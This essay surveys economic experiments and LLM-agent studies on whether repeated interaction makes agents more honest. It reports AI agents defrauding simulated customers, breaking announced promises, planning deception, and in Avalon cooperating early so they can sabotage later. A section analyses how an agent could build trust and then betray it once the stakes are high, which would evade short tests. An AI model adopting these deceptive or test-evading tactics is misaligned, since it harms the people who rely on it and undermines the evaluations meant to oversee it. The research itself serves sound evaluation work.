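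People learn something like backward induction, but slowly. Beginners switch between cooperating and defecting. With practice, they settle on cooperating until a certain round, provided the partner does too, and defecting from then on. This at first reduces defection in early rounds, but the first defection then comes earlier from one game to the next. Because these two changes have opposite effects, some earlier researchers reported that experience made people defect sooner, and others that it made them defect later. Simulations by Embrey and colleagues suggest that where conditions favour cooperation, some of it may survive even after long practice.

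When a test has a known end, the average over all rounds can hide how cooperation changes from round to round. Two groups may have the same average even though one cooperates at a steady, moderate rate and the other cooperates fully until near the end.

### The same partner, or a record that strangers can read

In all these repeated games, each player kept the same partner throughout. Duffy and Ochs (2004), whose experiment Dal Bó describes, tested how much this matters by holding the continuation probability at 0.9 and varying whether pairs stayed together. People cooperated 55% of the time when they kept the same partner and 6% of the time when they got a new random partner after each round. The prospect of many more rounds did almost nothing when a player's next partner had no way of knowing how that player had behaved before.

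In *Cooperation among strangers under the shadow of the future*, Camera and Casari found that groups of strangers interacting indefinitely could sustain cooperation even when they were anonymous, and that some ways of monitoring and punishing each other helped considerably. This fits Kandori's result for fixed groups whose members keep meeting at random.

Most markets fall between one-time and repeated dealings, because customers can read what earlier customers reported. Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2004), in *How Effective Are Electronic Reputation Mechanisms?*, compared three versions of a laboratory market, each lasting 30 rounds. A buyer decided whether to pay in advance, and a seller who was paid decided whether to ship the item or keep the money without shipping. In the first version, buyers met a different seller each time and knew nothing about that seller's past. In the second, they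 changed sellers but could see each one's shipping record, and in the third, they kept the same seller.

| Market | Buyers who paid | Paid sellers who shipped |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 37% | 39% |
| Strangers with a shipping record | 56% | 73% |
| Fixed partners | 83% | 87% |

A seller who takes the money and ships nothing breaks an implied promise, so these figures measure honesty more directly than choices in a prisoner's dilemma do. All three markets ran for the same number of rounds, so length cannot explain the differences between them. A public record alone raised the shipping rate by 34 percentage points, and keeping the same partner added another 14.

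*The Interplay between Competition and Feedback in Online Trading Networks* (2007) points out that the advantage of fixed partners contradicts the standard theory of reputation, because buyers with the same information can follow the same strategy whether or not they have fixed partners. The working-paper version, *How Effective are Online Reputation Mechanisms?* (2002), suggests that when partners change, a buyer who takes a chance on a seller bears all the risk but produces information that helps every later buyer. With fixed partners, the buyer who took the risk also gets the benefit. In later laboratory markets where sellers had to compete, the advantage of fixed partners largely disappeared.

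Being recognisable can therefore provide much of the incentive for honesty that a long relationship does. An agent that deals with each customer once but has a visible record may have more reason to be honest than one that deals with the same customers repeatedly but keeps changing its name.

### Repeated advice and the price of the truth

Wilson and Vespa (2020), in *Information Transmission under the Shadow of the Future*, studied lying itself, and their result is much less encouraging than those of the earlier experiments in which people expected to meet again. None of those experiments required anyone to say anything false.

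In their game, a sender learns whether an investment is good or bad, each equally likely, and recommends "invest" or "don't". The receiver then invests fully, partly or not at all. The receiver does best by investing fully when the investment is good and not at all when it is bad. The sender earns 1 if the receiver invests fully, 1/3 if partly and 0 if not at all, whether the investment is good or bad. After each round, the receiver finds out whether the recommendation was honest, and another round follows with probability 3/4.

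Lying can pay under these conditions, even though the sender expects three more rounds and the receiver discovers every lie. If the receiver acts on honest advice, the sender earns an average of only 1/2 per round. If the receiver punishes a lie by ignoring all later advice and always investing partly, the sender then earns 1/3 per round. By lying about a bad investment, the sender gains 1 immediately and loses 1/6 in each of the three expected later rounds, or 1/2 in total.

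The receiver can change this by investing partly, rather than not at all, after hearing "don't". Honest senders then average 2/3 per round. A lie now gains the sender only 2/3 and loses an expected total of 1, so the sender does better by being honest. Wilson and Vespa call the extra investment an information rent, which in effect rewards the sender for reporting bad news.

In one version of the experiment, the same two people stayed together for a whole game, and in another, everyone got a new partner every round. Each version had three sessions of 14 or 16 people, who played 20 games. The *Online Appendix to Information Transmission under the Shadow of the Future* (2019) reports that in the last eight games, senders lied about 83% of bad investments when partners changed and 74% when they stayed the same, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

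Expecting to meet again appeared to make senders somewhat more honest early in each game. In the first round, senders with a fixed partner lied about bad investments 59% of the time, compared with 81% for senders with changing partners, although the statistical evidence for this gap is weak. Senders with a fixed partner also lied about 20 percentage points less often after the receiver had followed a recommendation to invest or had rewarded an honest "don't" with partial investment. Senders with changing partners showed no such response.

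But honesty rarely lasted, because receivers rarely rewarded it. When a sender admitted that an investment was bad, the receiver usually invested nothing. When partners changed, senders who told the truth about a bad investment in the first round earned 42% less over the game than those who lied. Keeping the same partner removed most of this penalty but didn't make honesty clearly more profitable, since truthful senders still earned about 4% less, a gap well within the margin of error.

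As they gained experience, senders with fixed partners lied more often, misrepresenting 62% of bad investments in the first 12 games and 74% in the last eight. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, people learned to cooperate when they expected to play together for a long time. Two people who want to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma have an obvious way to split the gains equally, but a sender and a partner also have to agree on how much the partner will give up in exchange for the truth.

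Wilson and Vespa tested this explanation in several ways. In one version, senders had to state in advance what they would say about both good and bad investments, and receivers saw these statements at the end of each round. This let senders prove their honesty even when the investment was good. Truth-telling about bad investments rose only from 26% to 32%, so poor detection was not the main problem. When receivers could pay senders directly, truth-telling reached 57%.

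The largest change came when players could chat freely before each of the last eight games. Senders then reported 80% of bad investments truthfully. Independent readers found the information-rent arrangement in roughly three quarters of the chats, and only about 7% of the chats that discussed it mentioned punishment. Games in which players discussed the arrangement were much more likely to end with the receiver investing fully in every good project.

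Chatting may have worked partly in other ways. About 40% of the conversations mentioned truth or honesty, and people who promise to be honest may feel bound by the promise. However, discussing an arrangement without the extra payment had no clear effect on whether the receiver invested fully in every good project. This supports Wilson and Vespa's view that the price of the truth mattered more than talking itself, though only a few pairs discussed such an arrangement.

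### How much comes from rounds, uncertainty and recognition

Dal Bó's first-round figures roughly separate the effect of extra rounds on cooperation from the effect of an uncertain end. Going from one round to four with a known end raised cooperation by 24 percentage points, and making the end uncertain added another 12. When games averaged two rounds instead of four, the same steps added 3 and 18 points. With a known end, the gain from extra rounds had disappeared by the fourth round, and the whole remaining difference of 24 points came from the chance that the game would continue.

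The other two features depend on recognition. Duffy and Ochs found almost no cooperation when partners changed and could not be identified, despite a long and uncertain future. Bolton and colleagues found that a visible record helped even with a fixed number of rounds and a new partner each time. If an experimenter could add only one of the three features to a single encounter, these results would favour making the agent's past conduct visible to its next partner.

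That ranking may not carry over to lying. In the later games of Wilson and Vespa's experiment, keeping the same partner reduced lies by only about 9 points, while the opportunity to agree on terms reduced them by about 54. The continuation probability was the same throughout, so their results don't show whether people would lie more as a known last round approached. Gneezy's senders, who would not meet their receivers again, lied less often than Wilson and Vespa's fixed partners did. The games differ too much to compare directly, but what the receivers knew may matter. Gneezy's receivers knew nothing of the sender's incentives and mostly believed the message, whereas receivers in the repeated game knew the sender always wanted more investment. Senders who expect to be disbelieved may feel that lying does little harm, and a long relationship gives both sides time to form that expectation.

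## Does a longer future make AI agents more honest?

In Wilson and Vespa's experiment, people who kept the same partner continued to lie, largely because their partners rarely rewarded them for telling the truth. AI agents behaved in much the same way in Erlei and Meub's simulated market. That simulation comes closest to a like-for-like comparison of a single encounter with a long relationship.

### One round of repairs or sixteen

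Four expert agents sell repairs to four consumer agents, all running on GPT-5.1. Each consumer is equally likely to have a large or a small fault, and only the expert knows which. The expert can use a treatment that costs 6 and fixes either fault, or one that costs 2 and fixes only small faults. Consumers gain 10 from a successful repair but must pay even if it fails. They can also stay out of the market and collect 1.6.

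Under-treatment means giving the cheap treatment to a consumer with a large fault. Overcharging means giving the cheap treatment and billing for the costly one. In the single-round markets, experts with no stated objective typically asked 5 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the costly one. At those prices, an expert earns 2 by repairing a large fault honestly and 6 by giving the cheap treatment and billing for the costly one. The consumer notices under-treatment because the fault is still there, but can't tell an overcharged small repair from an honest large one.

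Each expert had to say how it would treat and bill every consumer, whether or not that consumer came to it. In 50 single-round markets, experts with no stated objective and experts told to maximise their own payoff always chose the cheap treatment and the higher bill. No consumer bought from either kind, so a count of completed frauds would have been zero.

In the longer version, a group traded for 16 rounds, and the instructions stated that number. Trade recovered because the experts cut their prices, and most consumers were buying by the fourth round. Honesty hardly improved, and experts with no objective or a selfish one still intended to defraud nearly every consumer in nearly every round.

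Experts behaved slightly better when consumers could tell which expert had treated them before. Among experts with no stated objective, intended under-treatment was about 6 percentage points lower and intended overcharging was about 2 points lower. Among selfish experts, under-treatment differed by only 0.4 points, which could be chance.

A one-sentence instruction had a far larger effect. Erlei and Meub told some experts to care only about fairness between themselves and the consumer, and others to maximise the pair's total payoff. In the 16-round markets, these experts under-treated between 2% and 6% of the time.

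Backward induction predicts that a known end will leave fraud unchanged, but it assumes consumers who foresee the fraud and refuse to pay more than 3. The GPT-5.1 consumers instead chose mostly by price and kept returning to experts that had cheated them. When the experts were selfish, the four consumers together earned $55 over the game if they could recognise the experts and $160 if they couldn't. They would have earned $102 by staying out.

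Because consumers chose by price, experts also had little to gain from honesty. Consumers paid experts with no stated objective about 4.6 on average, but the costly treatment cost the expert 6, so an expert that treated a large fault properly would have lost about 1.4. At such prices, an honest expert gains little from a returning customer, even when many rounds remain.

### The same market with people

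Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter ran this market with human participants in 2011, and Erlei and Meub compared the results with their own. The table shows how often sellers committed each kind of fraud. The GPT-5.1 experts in the table had no stated objective.

| Sellers | Kind of fraud | Not recognisable | Recognisable |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Under-treatment | 73% | 64% |
| People | Overcharging | 79% | 62% |
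| GPT-5.1 | Under-treatment | 99.8% | 87% |
| GPT-5.1 | Overcharging | 62% | 100% |

People also cheated often, but they were honest at least a fifth of the time even when nobody could recognise them. When they could be recognised, they under-treated and overcharged less. GPT-5.1 under-treated less but overcharged more when it could be recognised. This may be because consumers can detect under-treatment but not overcharging, so a seller protecting its reputation has a reason to avoid only under-treatment.

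But the rise in overcharging is weak evidence for that explanation, because the experts' stated intentions moved slightly in the opposite direction. Completed trades also depend on which experts consumers choose. When an expert had any customers, it served about three of the four consumers on average, so a few agents account for most completed trades.

The contrast between people and AI agents is clearer in markets where experts had to bill for the treatment they actually gave. Under-treatment by human experts fell from 53% to 36% when buyers could recognise them, but stayed at 99% or more among GPT-5.1 experts with no stated objective. Unlike the agents, the human experts could earn 1.6 by staying out of the market, but Erlei and Meub doubt that this mattered much.

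### Ten rounds of promises

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi and colleagues found that agents broke fewer promises over time in most games. The researchers ran 20 groups of each model through ten rounds of six games. In each round, five agents wrote private plans, announced their actions in turn and then privately chose what to do. Afterwards they saw what everyone had done and rated each other's trustworthiness from 1 to 5.

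Besides the Diner's Dilemma, the games were:

- Public Goods: each agent has 5 tokens and can put any number into a pool, which grows by half and is then split equally.
- Volunteer's Dilemma: an agent that volunteers gets nothing and the others get 1 each, but if nobody volunteers, everyone loses 5.
- Tragedy of the Commons: each agent catches up to five fish, and everyone gets nothing if the total catch is too large.
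- El Farol Bar: going out is enjoyable only if fewer than half of the agents go.
- Weakest Link: effort is costly, and the lowest effort in the group sets everyone's reward.

The table shows the percentage of announcements that agents broke in selected rounds, in groups where all five agents ran on the same model.

| Model and game | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, Diner's Dilemma | 90 | 97 | 100 | 92 |
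| Llama-4-Maverick, El Farol Bar | 100 | 99 | 98 | 99 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Diner's Dilemma | 100 | 6 | 22 | 21 |
| GPT-5.2, Public Goods | 97 | 62 | 11 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Public Goods | 100 | 17 | 6 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Tragedy of the Commons | 95 | 76 | 48 | 41 |
| Llama-4-Maverick, Weakest Link | 72 | 52 | 12 | 10 |
| GPT-5.2, Volunteer's Dilemma | 10 | 19 | 36 | 33 |

Shi and colleagues distinguish four patterns. In the first two rows, deception starts high and stays high. The Llama agents in the El Farol Bar game earned almost zero throughout, which is the payoff for staying home. They evidently kept announcing that they would go out, perhaps to discourage the others from going, and then stayed home.

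In the next three rows, the agents quickly learned to do what they had announced. Every Claude Opus 4.6 agent broke its announcement in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma, but only 6% did in the second. The rate fell more slowly for Claude Opus 4.6 in the Tragedy of the Commons and for Llama-4-Maverick in Weakest Link. Only GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma became clearly less reliable, breaking 10% of its promises in the first round and 31% to 38% from the fourth round on.

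Shi and colleagues interpret the rise in broken promises in the Volunteer's Dilemma as free-riding, but under 5% of them could be predicted from the agents' private plans. Most of the agents that broke a promise had planned to do what they announced and switched after hearing the others. Switching didn't benefit the agents either. Their average payoff fell from −0.12 in the first round to −1.53 in the last because too often nobody volunteered.

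### More honest without being more cooperative

In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude Opus 4.6's agents suddenly became more honest without becoming more cooperative. Their payoffs stayed at about 2.00, so they were still ordering the expensive meal but had begun to admit it, like the mixed groups with GPT-5.2.

In Public Goods, two models became more honest, but one became more cooperative and the other less. Because the pool grows by half, the average payoff is 5 plus half the average contribution, so average contributions can be calculated from payoffs. Claude Opus 4.6 agents gave nothing in the first round and about two tokens each in the tenth. GPT-5.2 agents gave about a quarter of a token at first and almost nothing by the end. GPT-5.2's broken promises fell from 97% to 5%, but measuring only contributions would have made the model look slightly worse.

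The reason may be that a false promise soon stops working. Once partners no longer believe "I'll order the cheap meal," an agent gains nothing by saying it falsely and may as well tell the truth. But that can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 kept making this false promise for ten rounds of the Diner's Dilemma, to partners that rated its trustworthiness at little more than 1 out of 5.

### What a one-round test would have concluded

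With all 18 combinations of model and game weighted equally, agents broke an average of 70% of their announcements in the first round, 50% in the second and 44% in the tenth. A one-round test would have overstated how often these agents broke their announcements over ten rounds, and adding a second round would have corrected most of the error.

A one-round test would also have given a misleading comparison of the models. In the first round, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 look similarly unreliable, with averages of 64% and 66% across the six games. By the tenth round, the averages are about 43% and 26%. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, a one-round test would have understated how often GPT-5.2 breaks promises.

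The average also hides differences between games. Between the first and last rounds, the rate of broken promises fell by at least 10 percentage points in ten of the 18 combinations of model and game, and rose by at least 10 points in one. In the other seven, it changed by 3 points or less. One of these was Claude Opus 4.6 in Weakest Link, where the model never broke a promise.

These changes can't show the effect of expecting a longer future, because the prompts never state the number of rounds, and the first-round prompts don't mention a second round. By round 2, an agent has seen others break their word and has learned that the game repeats, and either could explain the drop. To separate the two, an experimenter could tell half the groups in advance that they will play ten rounds, then compare how the two halves behave in round 1.

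These games also could not produce an end-game effect, because no agent knew which round was last. Across all 18 combinations, agents broke 46% of announcements in the ninth round and 44% in the tenth.

### Partners that don't learn

A longer interaction restrains a dishonest agent only if its partner reacts. In *When Agents Lie*, a Llama-4-Maverick agent played the Diner's Dilemma with four GPT-5.2 agents. When the Llama agent announced first, it earned 0.82 per round and the others earned 2.37 each. The GPT-5.2 agents broke 79% of their announcements. The Llama agent rated their trustworthiness below 2 out of 5, but its payoff implies that it still ordered the cheap meal in about three rounds out of ten and so helped pay for the others' expensive meals. The earnings gap lasted through all ten rounds.

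Shi and colleagues attribute such losses to Llama treating announcements as commitments while the other models treat them as cheap talk. This can't fully explain why Llama did even worse among Claude Opus 4.6 agents, earning 0.02 per round while they earned 2.62. Those agents broke only 14% of their announcements, so they mostly said openly that they would order the expensive meal. The Llama agent still ordered the cheap meal about half the time.

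### Does asking for a plan produce planned lies?

The three-stage design may encourage planned deception. Before each announcement, the agent answers one question about what action it plans to take and then another about what it will say in public. Separating the questions could suggest to the agent that the two might differ. In the games with the most broken promises, more than 90% of them were already in the agent's private plan.

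A one-shot study by the same group, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), gives a different impression. The researchers gave nine models the same six games but assigned the announcements instead of letting the agents choose them. On average, the models departed from the assigned announcement in 56.6% of cases. Most models' reasoning usually didn't acknowledge that they were breaking a promise.

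Comparing this 56.6% with the rates over ten rounds can't establish that repetition makes little difference, because the models were different. The one-shot study also assigned the agents' announcements, and an agent may be less likely to keep a promise it didn't choose to make. The assigned announcements covered every possible combination, including many that agents would be unlikely to produce themselves.

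Shi, Zhang and colleagues (*What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*) tested whether the planning was a product of the design by putting GPT-5.4 agents in a simulated settlement where they gathered resources. The agents had goals in story form and could send any message or none. No prompt mentioned deception or strategy, but 28.7% of the agents' messages were deceptive when they all had the same aims, compared with 21.7% when their aims conflicted.

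Agents were more likely to plan their deception when their goals conflicted. With shared goals, rounds of impulsive deception outnumbered rounds of planned deception by about four to one, and with conflicting goals the ratio reversed. Between 61% and 93% of the rounds with planned deception contained no deceptive message, because the agents withheld information instead. Competitive agents also wrote less and hoarded resources, which helps explain why they seem more honest when only messages are counted.

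This suggests that asking agents for a plan and then an announcement affects how they deceive, but isn't the only reason they do. An agent in *When Agents Lie* has to announce something every round, so it has to lie if it wants to hide its intentions, whereas in the settlement it could keep quiet.

Fabrication in the settlement rose twofold to sevenfold from early to late rounds, whereas broken promises in the ten-round games mostly fell. Fabrication rose as the settlement's resources ran down, so growing scarcity could explain the increase, rather than the length of the interaction.

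### Changing the chance of another round

The most direct way to study the effect of a longer future is to tell agents how likely another round is and vary that probability. The experiments that do this with language models measure cooperation and involve no promises or reports, so they bear on honesty only indirectly, as GPT-5.2's behavior in Public Goods shows. They can still test whether agents respond to a longer future, which a strategic agent must do for a longer future to make it more honest.

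In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered models in prisoner's dilemma tournaments against each other and against simple programs such as tit for tat. After each round the game ended with a probability of 10%, 25% or 75%, which the prompt stated. On average, this left nine, three or one third of a further round. With these payoffs, players can in theory sustain mutual cooperation only if the chance of another round is at least 50%, which is true in the first two cases but not the third.

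Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025, cooperated less when games were more likely to end. It cooperated 85% of the time when the probability of ending was 10%, 77% at 25% and 2% at 75%. GPT-4o mini, from 2024, cooperated 88%, 87% and 96% of the time, so its rate was highest when cooperation made least sense. It died out in the 75% tournament, where successful players multiplied from one phase to the next.

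Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and the mix of opponents changed during it. By the last phase of the tournament with the shortest games, only Gemini agents and copies of a program that opens by defecting remained. Gemini's 2% cooperation rate therefore partly reflects the opponents it met, though the mix of opponents doesn't explain why GPT-4o mini kept cooperating. Models older than these responded weakly or not at all to shorter games. Cutting the horizon from nine rounds to three reduced cooperation from 63% to 47% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and left it at about 80% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but these results are now mainly of historical interest.

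### Random endings and the wording of the prompt

In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) used six models to repeat Dal Bó's comparison of known and random endings. Four were from 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were from early 2025, so the results describe an earlier generation of models. The table shows the percentage of choices that were cooperative.

| Average length | Ending | People | Models |
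|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | Known | 10 | 16 |
| 1 round | Continuation probability of 0 | 9 | 33 |
| 2 rounds | Known | 10 | 21 |
| 2 rounds | Random | 27 | 38 |
| 4 rounds | Known | 21 | 24 |
| 4 rounds | Random | 38 | 38 |

The first two rows describe the same game, which always ends after one round. People treated the two versions alike, but the models cooperated twice as often when the prompt mentioned the chance of continuing, even though that chance was zero. Raising the probability of continuing from 0.5 to 0.75 increased cooperation by 10 percentage points among people and had no effect on the models. The models apparently responded to wording that suggested a future, but little to how long that future was.

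The average also combines models that behaved very differently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated every time when the chance of another round was zero, but only 38% of the time when told there was one round. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before answering, cooperated less than 10% of the time under every condition, so the prospect of more rounds made almost no difference for them.

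Changing the length of a game in an honesty test means changing the prompt, and a new sentence about the future may affect an agent through its wording alone. Researchers can check for this by adding a version that gives the continuation probability as zero, which keeps the sentence but removes any future rounds.

The effect of a longer future also depends on model size. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a 2024 model family, in a four-player public goods game. Only the largest, after training to follow instructions, gave more when the game had no fixed end, by 1.8 to 3.3 of its 20 tokens per round. Smaller models gave about the same either way. If current models follow the same trend, small agents may be as honest in a single encounter as in a long relationship because they don't take the future into account.

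### When agents know which round is last

People's contributions usually fall as a public goods game goes on, and they often drop again in a known last round. Teo found neither pattern in the Qwen models. Their contributions stayed level or rose, and at all but one sampling setting, even the largest model gave its usual amount when the prompt said the round was the last. Teo concludes that these models recognise the kind of game and apply a fixed response, without reasoning backward from the last round.

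More capable models do react to the end of a game. Teo cites a 2026 study by Affonso of 25 models, many of them larger than the Qwen models, in which models switched to defecting in the last round of games with a known end. The difference fits the idea that models change their behavior near the end only once they can reason about it. If so, results from the Qwen models may be a poor guide to how honest a current model will be just before it stops dealing with a partner.

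Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, describe a more gradual change in agents running on Gemini Pro. The agents competed for network capacity or chose how much to produce in a shared market. The researchers read the agents' written reasoning and fitted a formula to their choices. In this formula, the weight an agent gives to other players' payoffs is proportional to the number of rounds left, so it has fallen by half midway through a ten-round game. The weight also drops close to zero as soon as another player stops cooperating.

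In the last round, the agents also stop punishing others, because punishment can no longer influence anyone. This is sound strategic reasoning, but it doesn't make cooperation collapse from the first round, as backward induction predicts it would. The pattern is partly due to the prompts for cooperative play, which included an explanation of how the agents could gain by cooperating and an instruction to punish anyone who exploited them. When the prompt left out the number of rounds, agents switched erratically between short-term and long-term play.

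The 16-round repair market gives a more direct measure of honesty as the end approaches, because the experts knew when it would end and Erlei and Meub recorded how they cheated in each round. Among recognisable experts with no stated objective, intended under-treatment rose by about 0.4 percentage points per round. The advantage of being recognisable shrank by about half a point per round.

A strategic expert would commit more fraud as its reputation lost value, but the fraud rate rose only about 5 points over the game, from an already very high level. The estimate also comes from a straight line fitted to all 16 rounds, so it would largely hide any sudden increase in the last round.

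## Can an agent earn trust over many rounds in order to betray it?

The GPT-5.1 repair experts in Erlei and Meub's market cheated from the first round, so they never had much trust to betray. A more patient agent selling laptops to a shop could describe them truthfully for months, until the shop stops checking, and then lie about one large order. The agent would appear honest in any test that ended before that order.

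### When credibility is worth spending

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models how an agent can earn trust in order to betray it. A receiver relies on reports from a sender who may be a friend, with the same interests as the receiver, or an enemy, with opposite interests. The receiver can judge the sender only by its conduct, and learns after each decision whether the report was true. A single lie exposes the enemy, so the enemy tells the truth while little is at stake and lies once a decision is important enough to justify losing the receiver's trust.

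The laptop seller faces a similar choice. If the shop discovers every lie and its later orders are worth 9 in total to the seller, a lie that gains 3 on an ordinary order doesn't pay, but one that gains 12 on a bulk order does. A seller that expects the bulk order has even more reason to be honest beforehand, because the lie will work only if the shop still trusts the seller.

Sobel's theory also explains why people can benefit from long-term arrangements without binding contracts. An enemy has to provide accurate and useful information to become credible, so the receiver gains from the relationship until the enemy betrays that trust. Whether the receiver loses overall depends on how much more the last decision matters than the earlier ones.

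### What a clean record proves

How much a partner should learn from truthful reports depends on what a strategic sender would have done in the same rounds. Suppose the shop initially puts the chance that the seller is truthful regardless of its interests at 0.6. If a strategic seller would have told the truth with probability p in each round, then after n truthful reports the chance that the seller is honest is

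0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 · pⁿ).

If a strategic seller would have told the truth every time, p is 1 and the chance that the seller is honest stays at 0.6 after three truthful reports, so the shop has learned nothing about the seller's character. If a strategic seller would have told the truth only half the time, the chance rises to 0.6/0.65, or about 0.92.

The shop may underestimate the chance of a lie if it assumes the wrong p. A shop that thinks strategic sellers lie at random half the time will put the chance of a lie in the fourth report at about 4%. If strategic sellers are waiting until the fourth report to lie, the chance is 40%. A longer record makes the error worse. After ten truthful reports, the same shop would put the chance of a lie in the next one at about 0.03%, but it would still be 40% if strategic sellers were waiting until the eleventh to lie.

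A truthful report is therefore stronger evidence of honesty when the agent had more to gain by lying. For the shop, one honest report about a bulk order can be better evidence than a year of honest reports about single batteries.

### Borrowers who default late

Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, studied how people build and exploit trust in a lending game. One borrower dealt with eight lenders in turn. Each lender decided whether to make a loan, and the borrower then decided whether to repay it. As Schmidt (1994) explains in *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models*, each lender knew how the earlier loans had turned out. Lenders did best when a loan was repaid and worst when the borrower defaulted, with not lending in between. Most borrowers earned more by defaulting, but the experimenters gave a few of them payoffs that made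 repaying more profitable.

In theory, dishonest borrowers should repay early loans to pass for honest ones, much as a self-interested player imitates tit for tat. They should then default more and more often as the last round approaches. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) sets out the reasoning.

After many games, people behaved roughly as predicted, except that borrowers repaid more often and kept repaying for longer than predicted. Camerer and Weigelt calculated that this would be rational if lenders believed that another 17% of borrowers preferred to repay, beyond those the experimenters had created. That belief is plausible because many of Gneezy's senders told the truth at their own expense. But when Schmidt fitted several models to data from this and later experiments, the size of such adjustments varied between designs, so the 17% is not a general estimate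 of how many people are honest.

Lenders may not need to think about borrowers' motives. *Strategic Teaching and Equilibrium Models of Repeated Trust and Entry Games* (2002) analyses 28 sessions of eight-round games with a model in which one side learns only from experience, and some players on the other side notice this and behave well to "teach" their partners to trust them. The model fits the data modestly better than the alternative in the paper. If it is right, an agent could exploit partners that just repeat whatever has worked so far.

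### Truth-telling before a high-stakes round

Both sides gain from a repaid loan, so a borrower may repay for reasons other than preparing for a later default. *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2020) removed this shared benefit. One of its motivating cases is from the Second World War, when German counter-intelligence took over radio transmitters from a Soviet spy network and kept sending Moscow accurate information. The Germans presumably wanted to keep Moscow's trust until a false message would do the most damage.

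The experiment involved 417 people, mostly students in Paris, and each game lasted 20 rounds. In each round, a computer picked 0 or 1 at random and showed it only to the sender, who told the receiver which it was, truthfully or not. The receiver then chose any number from 0 to 1 and learned the correct answer. Receivers earned more the closer their number was to the correct answer, and human senders earned more the further away it was. Round 5 counted five times as much as any other round. One sender in five was a program that always told the truth, and receivers did not know whether their sender was a program or a person.

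The experimenters required each human sender to lie in 9, 10 or 11 of the 20 rounds, and told receivers that human senders lied half the time on average. The results therefore show when people choose to lie, but not how willing they are to lie.

Of the human senders, 28% told the truth for four rounds and lied in the fifth, twice the share of about 14% that theory predicts. This made them slightly more numerous than the truthful programs. In theory, a share well above 14% would make receivers suspicious of senders who had not yet lied, and the tactic would stop being worthwhile. But these senders did better than predicted, earning an average of 361 points over the first five rounds, compared with 292 for those who lied earlier.

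The tactic worked because receivers placed too much trust in senders with a clean record. Judging from the figures, a receiver who had seen four truthful messages faced roughly an even chance of a lie in round 5, but on average receivers chose numbers that would have been right if the chance were about 29%.

Ettinger and Jehiel attribute this to the same mistake the shop makes. A receiver who assumes that people lie half the time in every round starts with a 20% chance that the sender is a program. After four truthful messages, that estimate rises to 80%, so the receiver sees only a 10% chance of a lie in round 5. Of the receivers who had seen no lie by then, 57% trusted the sender at least as much in round 5 as before, while 24% became more cautious. The cautious group's choices were worth about 80 points more over the five rounds.

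An earlier version of the paper, Ettinger and Jehiel (2016), *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust*, gives enough detail to calculate how many points a sender loses and gains by building trust. Against a receiver who makes this mistake, a sender who tells the truth in the first four rounds earns about 36 points. Lying in round 1 and being distrusted from then on would earn 111 over the same rounds. But lying in round 5 earns the trusted sender 405 points, compared with 125 for the distrusted one, so the sender gives up 75 points to gain 280. If the receiver becomes suspicious in round 5, the sender gives up the 75 points and gains nothing in return.

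The experimenters also varied the game. The table shows the percentage of human senders who told the truth for four rounds and then lied in the fifth.

| Version | Observed | Predicted by standard theory |
|---|---|---|
| Basic game | 28 | 14 |
| Only one sender in ten is a truthful program | 25 | 7.5 |
| Round 5 counts ten times as much | 19 | 18 |
| Receivers know what senders gain | 19 | 14 |
| Game ends after round 5 | 5 | 14 |

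When receivers knew that human senders gained from misleading them, senders earned more in the first two games by using the tactic than by lying sooner, but not in the next three. Receivers also learned to be careful after being betrayed. In the last two games of the basic version, 30% of those who had met a sender using the tactic became cautious in round 5, compared with 3% of those who had not. An agent that remembers past episodes might learn in the same way.

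The last row of the table is the hardest to explain. Removing the 15 rounds after the high-stakes round almost eliminated the tactic, although in theory it should make no difference. Just 5% of senders used it, close to the 3% expected if everyone lied at random half the time. Senders in the short game could lie as often as they liked, but this is probably not the reason, because the earlier version of the paper reports that senders with the same freedom in a 20-round game behaved much like those in the basic game. Ettinger and Jehiel suggest that senders may have expected receivers to be less naive when the high-stakes round was also the last.

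### AI saboteurs that cooperate first

In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Ellawela (2026) looked for a similar tactic in AI agents. GPT-5.1 agents played 188 games of The Resistance: Avalon, in which some players are assigned to deceive the others. In the five-player version, three players are good and two are evil, and only the evil players and one good player know who is who. For each mission, a leader proposes a team, and everyone discusses and votes on it. Team members then secretly choose whether the mission should succeed. Good players must choose success, but an evil player can sabotage the mission. The evil side wins if three missions fail.

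In 128 of the games, the agents had memory across games. After each game, they learned everyone's role and wrote notes about each other, which they could read before later games.

One group of five agents played 50 games in a row. Ellawela counted positive words such as "trustworthy" and "reliable" in their notes on the first 20 games, then compared the two best-regarded players with the two worst-regarded. In the remaining 30 games, the best-regarded pair received 150 places on approved teams, 46% more than the other pair's 103. The difference was still 38% when Ellawela left out the places that leaders gave themselves.

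These reputations partly reflected which roles the players happened to draw. The notes described the player called Alice as "straightforward" 28 times after games in which Alice was good, and only once after a game in which Alice was evil. The game assigns roles afresh each time, so having been good before doesn't make a player any more likely to be good now. But a good reputation may still get an evil player onto a team. One agent warned that "anchoring off past games can be a trap".

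The 46% figure comes from comparing four named players in one series of games, so it is weak evidence that reputation caused the difference. For example, the well-regarded pair may have drawn good roles more often in the later games too, or argued more persuasively.

In another set of 18 games, Ellawela varied how much the agents reasoned before acting. The evil side let early missions succeed and sabotaged later ones in none of the six low-effort games, five of the six medium-effort games and four of the six high-effort games. The combined rate at medium and high effort was 75%, compared with 36% in 76 other five-player games at low effort.

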